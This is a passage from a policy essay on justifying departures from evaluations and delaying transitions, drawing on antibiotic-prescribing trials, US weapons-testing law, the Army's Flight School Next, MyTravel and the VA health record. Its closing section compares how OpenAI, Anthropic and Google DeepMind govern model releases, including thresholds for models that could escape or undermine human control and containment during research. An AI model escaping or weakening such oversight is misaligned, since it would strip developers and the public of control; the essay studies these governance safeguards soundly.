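A written justification should record the question the evaluators answered as well as their answer. If the decision-maker has since moved to a different question, it should also record when and why, and whether anyone asked the evaluators about the new one.

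### The argument for written reasons

The case for requiring written reasons depends on four premises:

1. People who have to write down their reasons will examine evidence that they would otherwise have ignored.
2. Some of them will then find that their case for departing from the evaluation is weaker than they thought.
3. Some of those people will change the decision, and not just the wording.
4. The benefits of these changes outweigh the cost of requiring reasons every time.

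If all four are true, requiring officials to write down their reasons improves decisions on balance. The first two are plausible for the F-35's second engine. If officials had tried in 2006 to write down what the engine would save in support costs, they would have noticed that nobody had analysed those costs. The third is less certain, because GAO pointed out the gap that year and the Pentagon still kept trying to cancel the engine until it succeeded.

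One objection to the fourth premise is that decision-makers lose useful discretion. An experienced commander may rightly distrust a test without being able to say exactly why. Officials may also learn that following an evaluator is safer for their careers than writing a memo that someone could later quote against them, and so follow some evaluations they ought to reject. The US courts reduce this problem by asking for a reasonable explanation and leaving the judgement to the agency. A commander could cite unusually dry weather during the test as a reason to doubt the result, without proving it wrong.

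Written reasons also take time. The House Armed Services Committee, in its *FY26 NDAA Conference Text Legislative Summary*, complained that by the time new weapons reach the troops, the threat has changed and the technology is out of date. The tritium exchange took almost seven months from the recommendation to the final decision, though most of that time was spent waiting for each side to reply. A short memo on a decision that someone has already thought through should take a few days, so if it takes months, the analysis was probably missing.

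Another objection to the third premise is that an official can decide first and then ask staff to find supporting arguments, which may only make the official more confident. Courts can refuse arguments that first appear in a lawsuit, and auditors can check the dates on documents, but neither can easily detect a memo written the day before the formal decision to support what the official already wanted.

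### Evidence from doctors

The best direct test of written reasons comes from medicine. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other infections that antibiotics do not help. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the protocol for a large American trial, starts from the possibility that many of these doctors already know the guidelines and more teaching would therefore achieve little.

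In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (2016), Meeker, Linder, Fox and colleagues randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, some or all of three interventions for 18 months. In one, called accountable justification, a clinician who ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections saw a prompt asking for a reason. The reason then appeared in the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If the clinician left the box empty, the record stated that they had given no justification. A clinician who cancelled the order did not have to write anything.

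In another intervention, the software suggested alternatives to antibiotics. In the third, clinicians received emails comparing them with the colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics. Linder, Meeker, Fox and colleagues (2017) then tracked prescribing for the year after the interventions stopped. The table gives the percentage of visits for these infections at which a clinician prescribed an antibiotic.

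| Group | At the start | After 18 months | A year after the interventions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 24.1% | 13.1% | 11.8% |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 10.2% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| Comparison with colleagues | 19.9% | 3.7% | 6.3% |

Prescribing fell by 7.0 percentage points more with accountable justification than in practices with no intervention (95 percent confidence interval, 2.9 to 9.1 points). But it also fell by 11 points in the practices with no intervention. All the clinicians had taken a course on the guidelines and knew they were in a study, which may explain some of that fall. A before-and-after comparison without a control group would have made the requirement to write reasons look more than twice as effective as it was.

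An earlier pilot shows how easily this could have happened. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, prescribing for the same kind of infection fell from 24.7 to 5.2 percent, but none of the three interventions had a significant effect. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review that covers both trials, gives an odds ratio of 0.98 for the pilot, or almost no difference. The confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 2.29, so the pilot was too small to rule out a large effect in either direction.

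Accountable justification changed what clinicians did but didn't give them a lasting habit, and most of its benefit disappeared after the prompts stopped. In the follow-up's estimates, which differ slightly from the original trial's, the gap between practices with accountable justification and practices with no intervention shrank from 8.1 to 1.6 percentage points within a year. The effect of comparing clinicians with their colleagues lasted better.

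*Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a more recent review of pediatric trials, found more consistent effects from accountability and feedback than from communication training, diagnostic tests or software alone. It considered the two together, so it cannot show how much written reasons contributed.

The antibiotic results also apply only partly to ministers and generals. The trial covered infections for which antibiotics are the wrong treatment, so any fall in prescribing counted as an improvement. It shows that having to write a reason makes people follow a recommendation more often. That makes decisions worse when the recommendation is wrong, and independent evaluations of weapons and drugs are wrong more often than the advice not to treat a cold with antibiotics.

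### When accountability improves judgement

Psychologists have studied more generally what happens when people know they will have to explain themselves. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this work in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder. Accountability works best when people learn of it before they form an opinion and do not know what their audience thinks. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and care more about how people reached their judgement than about the result.

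Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested some of these conditions in a 1989 experiment in which people gave their views on political questions. Participants who expected to explain themselves to someone whose opinions they did not know considered more sides of each question. Those who knew the listener's opinions tended to shift their own views towards them. Those who had already committed to a view spent their effort defending it. Accountability can also make judgements worse. In another 1989 experiment, Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict students' grades, and those who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details about the students.

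Official justifications often fail these conditions. Staff usually write them for a superior whose preference they know, after the organisation has committed itself. The Pentagon, for example, defended its engine decision to GAO in May 2006, after the budget proposal had gone to Congress. In the nuclear safety procedure, the Energy Secretary answers to a well-informed board that cares about accuracy, but the Secretary knows the board's view and may already have a position to defend.

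The research therefore supports telling decision-makers early that they will have to explain their decision, preferably before they see the evaluation or announce a preference. It gives much less support to asking for a memo at the end.

### Reasons that nobody reads

Evidence from hospital software is less encouraging than the antibiotic trial. Many prescribing systems warn clinicians when two drugs may interact dangerously, and some require clinicians to give a reason before dismissing the warning. Grizzle and colleagues (2007), in *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, examined about 292,000 dismissed warnings from six US veterans' medical centres. The software required a reason for dismissing any warning it classed as critical, but 53 percent of the entries for these warnings fell into the category "no reason provided", because clinicians could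 get past the warning without writing anything meaningful. Only 20 percent contained a reason that the researchers rated as useful to the pharmacist checking the prescription.

Dismissing a warning is often the right decision. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, found that clinicians dismissed about half of all medication warnings, and that about half of the dismissals reviewed were appropriate. A clinician who sees many irrelevant warnings a day has little reason to answer each one carefully, and may then answer an important one just as carelessly.

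Both kinds of software asked busy clinicians to type a reason, but the antibiotic prompt appeared only for a few diagnoses, and a blank answer showed in the patient's record. Those differences may explain why it worked better, although no trial has tested them separately. They suggest requiring written reasons only when a decision-maker rejects an evaluation's overall recommendation or one of its main findings, and sending the reasons to someone who will read them and can reply. The general would then have to explain to the testers why the army is buying the radio despite their advice to delay, but would not have to answer every minor comment in their report.

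## Delaying a transition until the evidence is in

Delaying a transition means holding back a switch, roll-out or release until a stated test, report or comparison is complete. Without this delay, a general who has to justify buying a radio against the testers' advice can still sign the contract first and write the justification later.

Suppose an army will not issue its new radio until testers have run it for 400 hours. The army has delayed the radio rather than cancelled it, because it will go ahead if the results are good. A pilot is a small trial, such as giving the radio to one battalion, and often supplies the evidence needed to end the delay. In a staged roll-out, the army has already begun the switch, perhaps one brigade at a time, and can stop between brigades. These arrangements often overlap, as when an army runs a pilot during a delay and then attaches a new condition to each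 stage of the roll-out. AI developers have paused training and releases on similar terms. A postponement with no stated condition is different, because nobody can say what would end it.

### What a delay is for

The most obvious purpose of a delay is to get the evidence while it can still change the decision. If the army learns in March that the radio fails after forty hours, and the contract is due in June, it can demand a better battery or choose another radio. A year after the contract, the same finding would mostly be useful for estimating the cost of repairs. GAO's advice to reconsider the Navy's network lapsed for this reason.

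A delay can also keep the old system available. Once an army has sold its old radios and let the repair contracts lapse, it may have to keep using a bad replacement. Congress often restricts the retirement of aircraft for this reason. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, it limited retirements of the E-3 Sentry, an ageing radar aircraft, to preserve a minimum fleet until a replacement is assured, according to The Aviationist's *FY2026 NDAA* (2025). Keeping the old aircraft makes more sense if work on the replacement continues, and Congress also barred the Air Force from using that year's money to end the prototype contract for the replacement, the E-7A.

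The last purpose is to remove the advantage of acting first and explaining later. Unlike sunk costs, the costs of stopping should count when deciding whether to continue. These may include cancellation fees, retraining staff and buying back equipment. A switch that was a poor idea at the start can therefore become worth finishing, and an official who knows this can secure it by moving quickly. Canada's early involvement with the F-35 ruled out a fair competition in much this way.

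### The operational test requirement

The main American law of this kind is section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, which Congress first passed in 1989. It applies to major weapons programmes. The Pentagon normally starts by buying a weapon in small numbers, called low-rate initial production, which supplies the testers and gets the factory working. The law controls the step from there to full production:

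1. The Director of DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, approves the test plan in writing, including the planned funding.
2. Testers try the weapon in realistic conditions. Computer modelling or a review of design documents is not enough. The manufacturer's employees may take part only to the extent that they would operate, maintain or support the weapon in combat.
3. The Director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
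4. The Director sends the report to the Secretary of Defense, two under secretaries and the defence committees of Congress. The committees must get exactly the text that the Secretary got, along with any comments the Secretary wants to add.
5. Only after the committees have received the report may the department make its final decision on full production.

The fourth step guards well against omission and selective use. A Secretary who thinks the testers were wrong can say so in the comments, but Congress will read the comments next to the original report.

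The law requires the department to finish the test, but the weapon does not have to pass. If the Director reports that a radio is unsuitable for combat, the department can still order 50,000 of them the next day. Congress set a stricter rule for missile defence in another chapter of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. The Secretary may not deploy a covered system, or decide on its final production, unless realistic tests have shown a high probability that it will work. This rule makes the decision depend more on test results, but it could leave the country without a defence that would have worked some of the time.

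Troops sometimes need a weapon before testing is over, and since 2006 section 4171 has covered this case too. If the department decides to put a system into operational use, or to release procurement money for it, before the final production decision, the Director must send the report as soon as practicable afterwards. The report comes too late to inform that first decision, and soldiers may already be carrying the weapon, but it can still lead to repairs or a smaller order. This seems a reasonable compromise in a war, though an official could also use it to avoid the delay in peacetime.

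A bigger weakness is that "low-rate" production can still yield many aircraft. The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 only in March 2024, when Lockheed Martin had already delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft, so there was little left to decide.

The law also does not require anyone to compare the new weapon with the old one. A 2017 act lets a military department send Congress such a comparison alongside the Director's report if the data are available without further testing. The Director can therefore find a new radio suitable for combat without anyone telling Congress whether the old one was better. The arrangement also depends on the Director having enough staff to plan and analyse the tests, and the Pentagon cut the Director's office sharply in 2025.

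### Flight School Next

Section 4171 covers weapons, so Congress wrote a separate condition when it had doubts about a new way of training helicopter pilots. The Army trains about 1,250 new helicopter pilots a year at Fort Rucker, Alabama. Since 2016 they have learned on the UH-72A Lakota, a twin-engine helicopter made by Airbus. Under a programme called Flight School Next, the Army decided to hand the school to a contractor that would own and maintain the aircraft and supply the instructors. The contractor would use a simpler, single-engine helicopter.

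The Army's main argument was that the Lakota is too easy to fly. General James Mingus, then the Army's vice chief, said it "almost flies itself", according to Breaking Defense's *Inside six helo companies gunning for the Army’s Flight School Next program*. Major General Clair Gill, who commands the Army's aviation centre at Fort Rucker, said experienced pilots had told the Army's leaders that new pilots were good at operating systems but weak at basic flying. Gill partly blamed the Lakota, an advanced trainer, for this and for a worsening trend in accidents. The Army also expected to save money.

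Some instructors outside the Army agree about the aircraft. Kurt Rosell, a civilian who has taught many military pilots moving to civilian flying, told Military Times that students need a foundation before anyone adds complex systems (*Army moves toward contractor-run pilot training after years of safety concerns*, 2026).

Airbus disputed nearly all of this. Its Washington operations director, Steve Burns, told Breaking Defense that instructors can easily turn off the Lakota's autopilot and stability aids, as the British do. He also argued that a more basic trainer makes little sense when Army pilots will go on to complex twin-engine aircraft such as the Black Hawk and the Apache. The Army already owns its Lakotas, and someone would have to pay for a new fleet. In a statement to Defense One (*As Army narrows field for its flight-school outsourcing contract, Congress says*), Airbus put the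 taxpayer's investment in the Lakota at $2.2 billion and proposed, as a compromise, that students train on both the Lakota and a single-engine helicopter.

The $2.2 billion is a sunk cost, but the rest of Airbus's case deserves an answer, even though the company had a contract to protect. The competition could not provide that answer because the Army's draft requirements called for a single engine, which ruled out the Lakota unless the Army changed them. A competition among single-engine helicopters cannot show that any of them trains pilots better than a Lakota with its autopilot switched off.

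A trial could have tested this. In April 2025 the Army awarded a contract for a pilot programme (Mattox, 2025, *MICC awards contract to transform Army aviator training*), and students began learning on a single-engine aircraft. The programme aimed to strengthen basic skills and give each student more flying time, according to the U.S. Army's *Flight School Students Lead Change for the Future of Army Aviation*. To settle the argument with Airbus, the Army would need to compare these students with a similar group trained on the Lakota, ideally after both had moved on to their operational aircraft. Even then, severe accidents are too rare for a one-year trial to show whether the new training prevents them.

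### The condition in the 2026 defence act

The House Armed Services Committee supported the Army's changes in *Ready Capable Lethal Fighting Forces* but required a business case analysis. The June 2025 text of the committee's *H.R. 3838* would have blocked all of that year's money for Flight School Next until the Secretary of the Army had analysed the current training and the options for changing it, and then briefed both armed services committees.

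According to Defense One, the final act instead barred the Army from spending money to "solicit proposals or award a contract" for transforming the training until it had submitted a detailed report on its one-year pilot programme and its Secretary had briefed Congress on cost-effectiveness and the reasons for changing the aircraft or training systems.

The change promised better evidence, since a report on real students is stronger than a business case built on assumptions. But it dropped the House text's explicit requirement to analyze the existing school and other options, which would have made it harder to leave out a modified Lakota. Without that requirement, the Army could describe a successful trial in detail and still not show that the new school was the best choice.

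The ban on soliciting proposals also came too late to stop the main solicitation. The Army had already issued its call for solutions by 3 December 2025, according to *ACC-RSA’s Flight School Next Team Provides Update on Aviation Training Efforts* (Nelson, 2025). President Trump signed the act on 18 December, according to *FY26 National Defense Authorization Act* (NGAUS, 2025), a summary by the National Guard's association.

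The Army continued the competition. Lockheed Martin, Bell and M1 Support Services, a Texas company, said in January that they had advanced to the next stage, and Bell and M1 announced further progress in April. It is debatable whether moving bidders into a second phase counts as soliciting proposals, since a lawyer could argue that the Army was only assessing proposals it already had. Either way, the Army was narrowing the field for an award planned for September while Congress was supposed to be waiting for evidence on whether to hold a competition. An unfavourable report on the trial would have meant throwing out months of work by the Army and several companies.

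On 13 August 2026 the Army awarded the contract to M1, which will use the Robinson R66 helicopter. The contract can last up to 26 years and is worth up to $10 billion, according to the Army's announcement, which JustHelicopters reprinted as *Army Announces Flight School Next Selection to Modernize Aviator Training* (2026).

It is unclear whether the Army had met the condition by then. It could have, since a one-year trial that started in spring 2025 would have ended in time for a report. But the Army mentioned neither the report nor the briefing in its announcement, and Sampson did not report in *Army shifts helicopter training to a contractor-run model* (2026) that Congress had received them. The Aviationist's *U.S. Army Selects M1 for Flight School Next Program* (2026) described the R66 as still flying in an Army demonstration at Marianna, Florida, that month, which may have been a later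 phase of the trial or a separate one. The House Armed Services Committee summarised the requirement more loosely in *The FY26 NDAA*, as completing "a proof-of-concept plan" before the award.

The Army could clear this up by publishing the report, or at least the date it sent the report. If the Army met the condition, publication would have little downside.

The Army's earlier analyses are also hard to compare with the award. Alabama Power's *Flight school students at Alabama’s Fort Novosel lead major Army aviation change* said the Army's aviation centre was doing independent studies to validate the idea of Flight School Next. But Gill, the programme's leading advocate, commands that centre, so these studies were not independent in the sense used here. The Army cited no findings from them when it announced the award. Gill promised "significant long-term savings" but gave no figure.

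The clearest earlier judgement is the Army's own choice of the Lakota. Before 2016, its students flew the TH-67, a single-engine Bell helicopter. Army leaders argued at the time that a twin-engine trainer with a digital cockpit would better prepare pilots for the aircraft they would fly later, which is roughly what Airbus argues now. The Army may have good reasons for changing its mind after watching students learn on the Lakota for ten years. In a documented comparison, it would set out its old reasoning, the accident and training records since then, and which parts of that reasoning the records showed to be wrong.

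Such a comparison would also need the cost per pilot of training on the Lakota, calculated the same way as the cost for the new school. If the Army spends the full $10 billion over 26 years and keeps training 1,250 pilots a year, the new school will cost about $308,000 per pilot, which is an upper limit rather than a forecast.

The Army still has time to use the evidence. The first order under the contract covers a transition of three to four years, and the Army buys further work through later orders. It could keep enough Lakotas and instructors to run the old school until M1's first graduates have gone on to their operational aircraft, then compare them with the old school's graduates before placing the larger orders.

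### MyTravel

The Pentagon's attempt to replace its travel-booking system shows the risk of ordering a switch before checking what the new system lacks. GAO found that the old Defense Travel System was responsible for nearly $1 billion in improper payments from fiscal year 2016 to 2018. The department started developing a replacement, MyTravel, in 2018 and told the military services to start using it in 2022. Less than a year later it abandoned MyTravel, a $374 million programme, and went back to the old system.

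The services' finance systems could not automatically process changes to MyTravel transactions, so staff had to correct them by hand. As a result, the department could not rely on MyTravel for the data it needed to pass an audit. GAO found that officials worked out what the services needed only after the system went live, and had dropped features of the old system without realising how much people used them. GAO's Vijay D'Souza told Federal News Network that the problem "shouldn't have been a surprise".

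More time alone would not have saved MyTravel, because the department had four years between starting work and ordering the switch and never asked the services the right questions. It needed to set a specific condition for the switch, for example that each service process a month of real trips through its own finance system without manual corrections. A test like that might have taken a few weeks. The department did keep the old system, which is why it could reverse the decision quickly.

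D'Souza also criticised the lack of a central manager who could make difficult decisions. Delaying a transition also requires someone who can stop a roll-out when a test goes badly. Each service was responsible for promoting MyTravel to its own staff, and nobody had clear authority over the changes MyTravel needed.

### The Veterans Affairs health record

Testers at the Department of Veterans Affairs found hundreds of serious faults in its new electronic records system before the first hospital, in Spokane, Washington, switched to it in October 2020. The department had fixed most of them by then. In February 2021 the Government Accountability Office advised it to postpone the switch at other hospitals until it had dealt with any remaining or new faults in the two most serious categories, and the department agreed.

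GAO's advice is a good model of a delayed transition. GAO advised the department to wait until the serious findings were resolved, but not to give up the new system or fix every minor fault first. Staff could check at any time how many serious findings were still open. The department began a broader review in March 2021, and no other hospital switched until March 2022.

In July 2022 the department's inspector general reported that the new system had sent more than 11,000 orders for care at Spokane to a queue that staff did not know existed. The department's own reviewers linked this to 149 cases of harm to patients. The delay also meant that only one hospital was using the system for most of that time, so the fault reached far fewer patients than it might have. But staff discovered the queue through use at a real hospital, which is evidence that some faults are hard to find by testing first.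 The department switched four more sites in 2022, then halted most of the remaining roll-out in April 2023 to fix continuing problems, so resolving the known findings was evidently not enough to make the system ready.

### When waiting is worth its cost

Waiting for a test makes sense if the losses it is likely to prevent are larger than the cost of the delay. In symbols, a decision-maker should wait if

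*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the new system is bad, *d* is the chance that the test reveals this and the decision-maker then acts on it, *L* is the loss avoided by not switching to a bad system, and *C* is the expected cost of waiting.

If the army's new radio works, it will save $20 million over ten years compared with the old radios, or $2 million a year. The general thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it will fail in the field. If the army has already sold its old radios when that happens, it will lose $60 million. A six-month test costs $1 million, has a 75 percent chance of exposing a bad radio, and never rejects a good one.

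By waiting, the army can expect to avoid a loss of 0.20 × 0.75 × $60 million, or $9 million. The test costs $1 million, and if the radio works, the army also gives up six months of savings worth $1 million. The expected cost of waiting is therefore $1 million + 0.80 × $1 million, or $1.8 million. This is less than the $9 million, so the general should wait. With these figures, the test would be worthwhile even if the chance of failure were only about 5 percent.

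The answer changes if the circumstances do:

| Situation | Expected loss avoided | Expected cost of waiting | Wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $9.0 million | $1.8 million | Yes |
| The old radio is so bad that six months' delay costs $12 million instead of $1 million | $9.0 million | $10.6 million | No |
| The army keeps its old radios in store, so a failure costs only $10 million | $1.5 million | $1.8 million | No, narrowly |
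| The general will buy the radio whatever the test finds | Nothing | $1.8 million | No |

The third row shows why a staged roll-out can sometimes replace a delay. If the army can easily go back to the old radio, it can learn by using the new one, although storing and maintaining the old radios costs money that the table leaves out. The last row shows how conditions that legislators impose on an unwilling agency can fail. A report that the agency writes after making up its mind adds months to the schedule and prevents no losses unless Congress is prepared to act on it.

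Decision-makers rarely know these numbers, but they can often tell which one is in dispute. Gill and Airbus disagreed mainly about *C*, because Gill thought that every extra year with the Lakota was doing damage and Airbus did not.

### The case against delay

People who call for a delay tend to treat the old system as safe because it is familiar. If Gill is right about the Lakota, each year of waiting sends about 1,250 more pilots to their units with weak basic skills, and some of them may die as a result. More than a dozen Army aviators died in helicopter crashes in the first half of fiscal year 2023 alone, according to Military Times. Deaths caused by waiting would not appear in any evaluation of the new school. Drug regulators have the same problem. If they approve a harmful drug, its victims can be identified and can sue, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a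 good drug had arrived a year sooner. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for too much evidence.

Delay can also cost money directly. Gill told reporters that if the Army did not replace the Lakota, it would have to reinvest in the existing fleet and "spend more money to create the same aviator". Bidders have to keep their teams and suppliers ready while they wait, and they are likely to include some of that cost in their prices.

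A delay may also never end. Opponents can always ask for another study, and a company that supplies the old system earns money for as long as the studies last. Meanwhile, the evidence goes out of date. D'Souza made a similar point about the Pentagon, which had still not finished its six-year plan for modernising its old travel system years after abandoning MyTravel. By the time an organisation has made a plan, D'Souza argued, things have changed. Some of the most important evidence also comes only from use, as it did at Spokane, so an organisation cannot have complete evidence before it makes the transition.

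These arguments are strong enough to defeat any general rule that decision-makers should wait when unsure, but they are weaker against a short delay tied to a particular test. Flight School Next will take three or four years to replace the old school, so waiting three more months for a report on the trial would have lengthened the process by less than a tenth. The Army could have used the time to try Airbus's cheaper idea of turning off the Lakota's automatic aids, which might have helped some students sooner than a new fleet could.

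The accident figures are also weaker evidence for urgency than they seem. In November 2026 ExecutiveGov's *Army Seeks Aviation Readiness Changes as Accidents Rise* reported that Michael Obadal, the Army's under secretary, had tied the rise in accidents to pilots and crews who were not flying enough to stay proficient. The Army had more accidents that year than three years earlier despite flying 150,000 fewer hours. During a halt to flying in 2023, the Army had found that its pilots were much less experienced than those of the Iraq and Afghanistan wars. A better flight school might help, but it cannot give pilots more hours once they have joined their units. If a shortage of flying time is the main cause, a few more months with the Lakota would have done less harm than Gill feared.

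A decision-maker can answer most of the remaining objections when setting the condition. The condition should name the test, the result that would change the decision, and a date by which someone must decide even if the evidence is incomplete. It should also allow early use in an emergency, as section 4171 does, and specify who pays to keep the old system running. The deadline needs particular care, because without one, whoever controls the evidence can control the decision. Under Congress's condition for Flight School Next, the Army wrote the report, so it had every reason to finish it. Under section 4171, the report comes from DOT&E, which no longer has enough staff to write it, so a weapons programme could wait months. A fixed date would prevent that delay, but it would also let the department underfund its testers and then proceed without them. For major weapons, it seems better to keep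 the requirement and fund the testers.

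## Who can overrule an evaluation when an AI model is released

Congress could order the Army to wait for a report on its flight school because Congress controls the Army's money. AI developers mostly set their own conditions for releasing a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules for models that might help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, or that might escape human control. Under all three, people inside the company make the final decision and can release a model that its own testers think is not ready. Several governments now regulate these releases, mostly by requiring developers to explain what they do. Developers do not have to ask permission first.

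### The developers' rules

All three companies use thresholds, which are levels of ability that the company has decided in advance will require stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the High threshold for biology if it can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The Critical threshold covers unprecedented dangers, such as a model that can help an expert develop a new threat as dangerous as the worst known agents.

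The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is older, and the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But OpenAI still rated new models against the old thresholds in a November safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

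| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates the model? | Staff, and outside testers if OpenAI thinks the model needs them | Staff, usually with comments from outsiders | Staff, and outside experts "as needed" |
| Who receives the findings? | An internal Safety Advisory Group, then the chief executive | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, then the board and a trust | An unnamed "governance function" |
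| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same governance function |
| Who may overrule them? | The board | Nobody named, but the board and the trust must approve some reports | Nobody named |
| Must they write down reasons? | Yes | Yes, in regular Risk Reports | Staff must write a risk assessment, and a safety case for the most capable models |
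| Who reads the reasons? | The board on request, staff in summary, and the public for major releases | The board, the trust, staff and the public, with some redactions | Mainly people inside Google, and governments in some cases |

### From test results to a release

OpenAI gives the most detailed procedure:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a dangerous request, so that the results show what a determined attacker could get out of it. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
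2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group can first ask for a closer look, such as a laboratory study or tests by outsiders.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and suggests better ones.
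5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also describes reviews at earlier stages. A model starts in research, cut off from the internet. It then goes to employees for practical work, and finally to customers and the public. It needs a safety review before each move. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

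The stated use matters because OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. During research it relies heavily on containment, since it cannot yet be confident about how the model will behave. By release it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls built into the product. A sound safety case for research could therefore give little support for a release, because the containment it relied on would be gone.

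The November statement is vaguer than the framework about who does the reviewing. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews every covered release. In the statement, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The wording may just be loose, but an auditor would need to know whether the group had seen a particular safety case.

Anthropic's main document, the Risk Report, covers all its public models and is published every three to six months. The company also publishes a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Staff experts write the Risk Report, and colleagues check it for weak arguments and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy.

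The rules are looser for models that only Anthropic's staff use. Once the company determines that such a model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report must explain how Anthropic decided to deploy the model internally and whether the decision still looks reasonable. The report is a useful check on past decisions, but staff may have been using the model for months by the time it is published.

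Google DeepMind's staff run "early warning evaluations" to learn when a model is nearing a dangerous level of ability. If the model reaches one of the highest levels, they add a safety case to their assessment of the remaining risk, and the release must wait until "the appropriate governance function" accepts that risk. The same rule applies to high-risk internal uses of models that could greatly speed up AI research or undermine human control. It does not cover internal use of a model that could help someone build a weapon, because Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions enough to stop its own staff from misusing the model.

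The framework never identifies the governance function, so someone who wanted to know who had accepted a particular risk would have to guess. It is probably the Launch Review forum, which Google (2026) names as the body that approves Google DeepMind's model releases.

### Who can reverse the decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot stop a release. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair. They can also make decisions without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". When OpenAI announced the framework, it described the group's recommendations as guidance. OpenAI's leaders can drop a member by not reappointing them, whereas a President who removes the Pentagon's chief weapons tester must tell Congress why.

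The board is a stronger check because it can reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from the company's leaders. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for the charity controlling OpenAI to keep its powers, reports that the committee can require safeguards, including halting a release. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had formally requested a delay twice and had often asked for more information before a final review. This testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than receive reports. But outsiders would need to know which models it delayed, and why, to judge whether it intervenes often enough.

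If a model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI specifies those safeguards itself, so it also controls when the halt ends, which makes the rule weaker than a veto. The rule first applied to a model called Astra. *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 OpenAI statement, places the model in the Critical category for cybersecurity and covers the safeguards required.

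At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must promptly send their decision, along with the Risk Report and the internal feedback on it, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. Including the feedback is a good protection against omission, because the directors can read staff criticisms that the report may have softened or left out. US law on weapons testing protects test reports in a similar way.

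But Anthropic's directors receive all this after the decision. Although a board can normally overrule its chief executive, the policy requires approval by the board and the trust only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risk other developers already create. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this requirement as an extra commitment for special cases.

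The Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports that someone has broken it. These duties are difficult to combine, and Anthropic has partly addressed the problem. Staff can report a breach to an executive outside the officer's chain of command, and if the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director.

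Decision-makers also have considerable influence over the rules. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group comments on proposed changes to the framework, and the company's leaders decide whether to adopt them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the changes strengthened outside scrutiny. According to Anthropic (2026), the 29 April version let the trust request an external review and approve the reviewers. Anthropic keeps the earlier versions public, with a list of changes, so readers can compare them.

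### Who can see a departure

OpenAI promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. For major releases, the company promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for going ahead, though it may redact or summarise them.

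The list of what OpenAI will publish does not include the group's recommendation. Suppose the group advises the chief executive to wait a month for better safeguards, but the chief executive releases the model at once. An employee could ask for the summary and see that the company had overridden the group. But a member of the public would read reasons for the release and might well assume the group had agreed with them.

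Anthropic gives more people the information to notice when a decision departs from an earlier evaluation. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, and all staff with ordinary clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. In the public version, the company acknowledges each redaction and tries to give a brief reason for it. It must also say whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks, and why. But the report covers many models at once, so readers may struggle to tell what the evaluators thought of a particular model when it was released.

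Google DeepMind commits to less. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, the company aims to share relevant information with governments and may also share it with other organisations. The framework's governance section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures" but not who carries them out. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the April update as a whole but calls this section thin. That seems fair, because even if Google DeepMind's reviews are excellent, nothing in the framework would help an outsider find out if the company released a model against its evaluators' advice.

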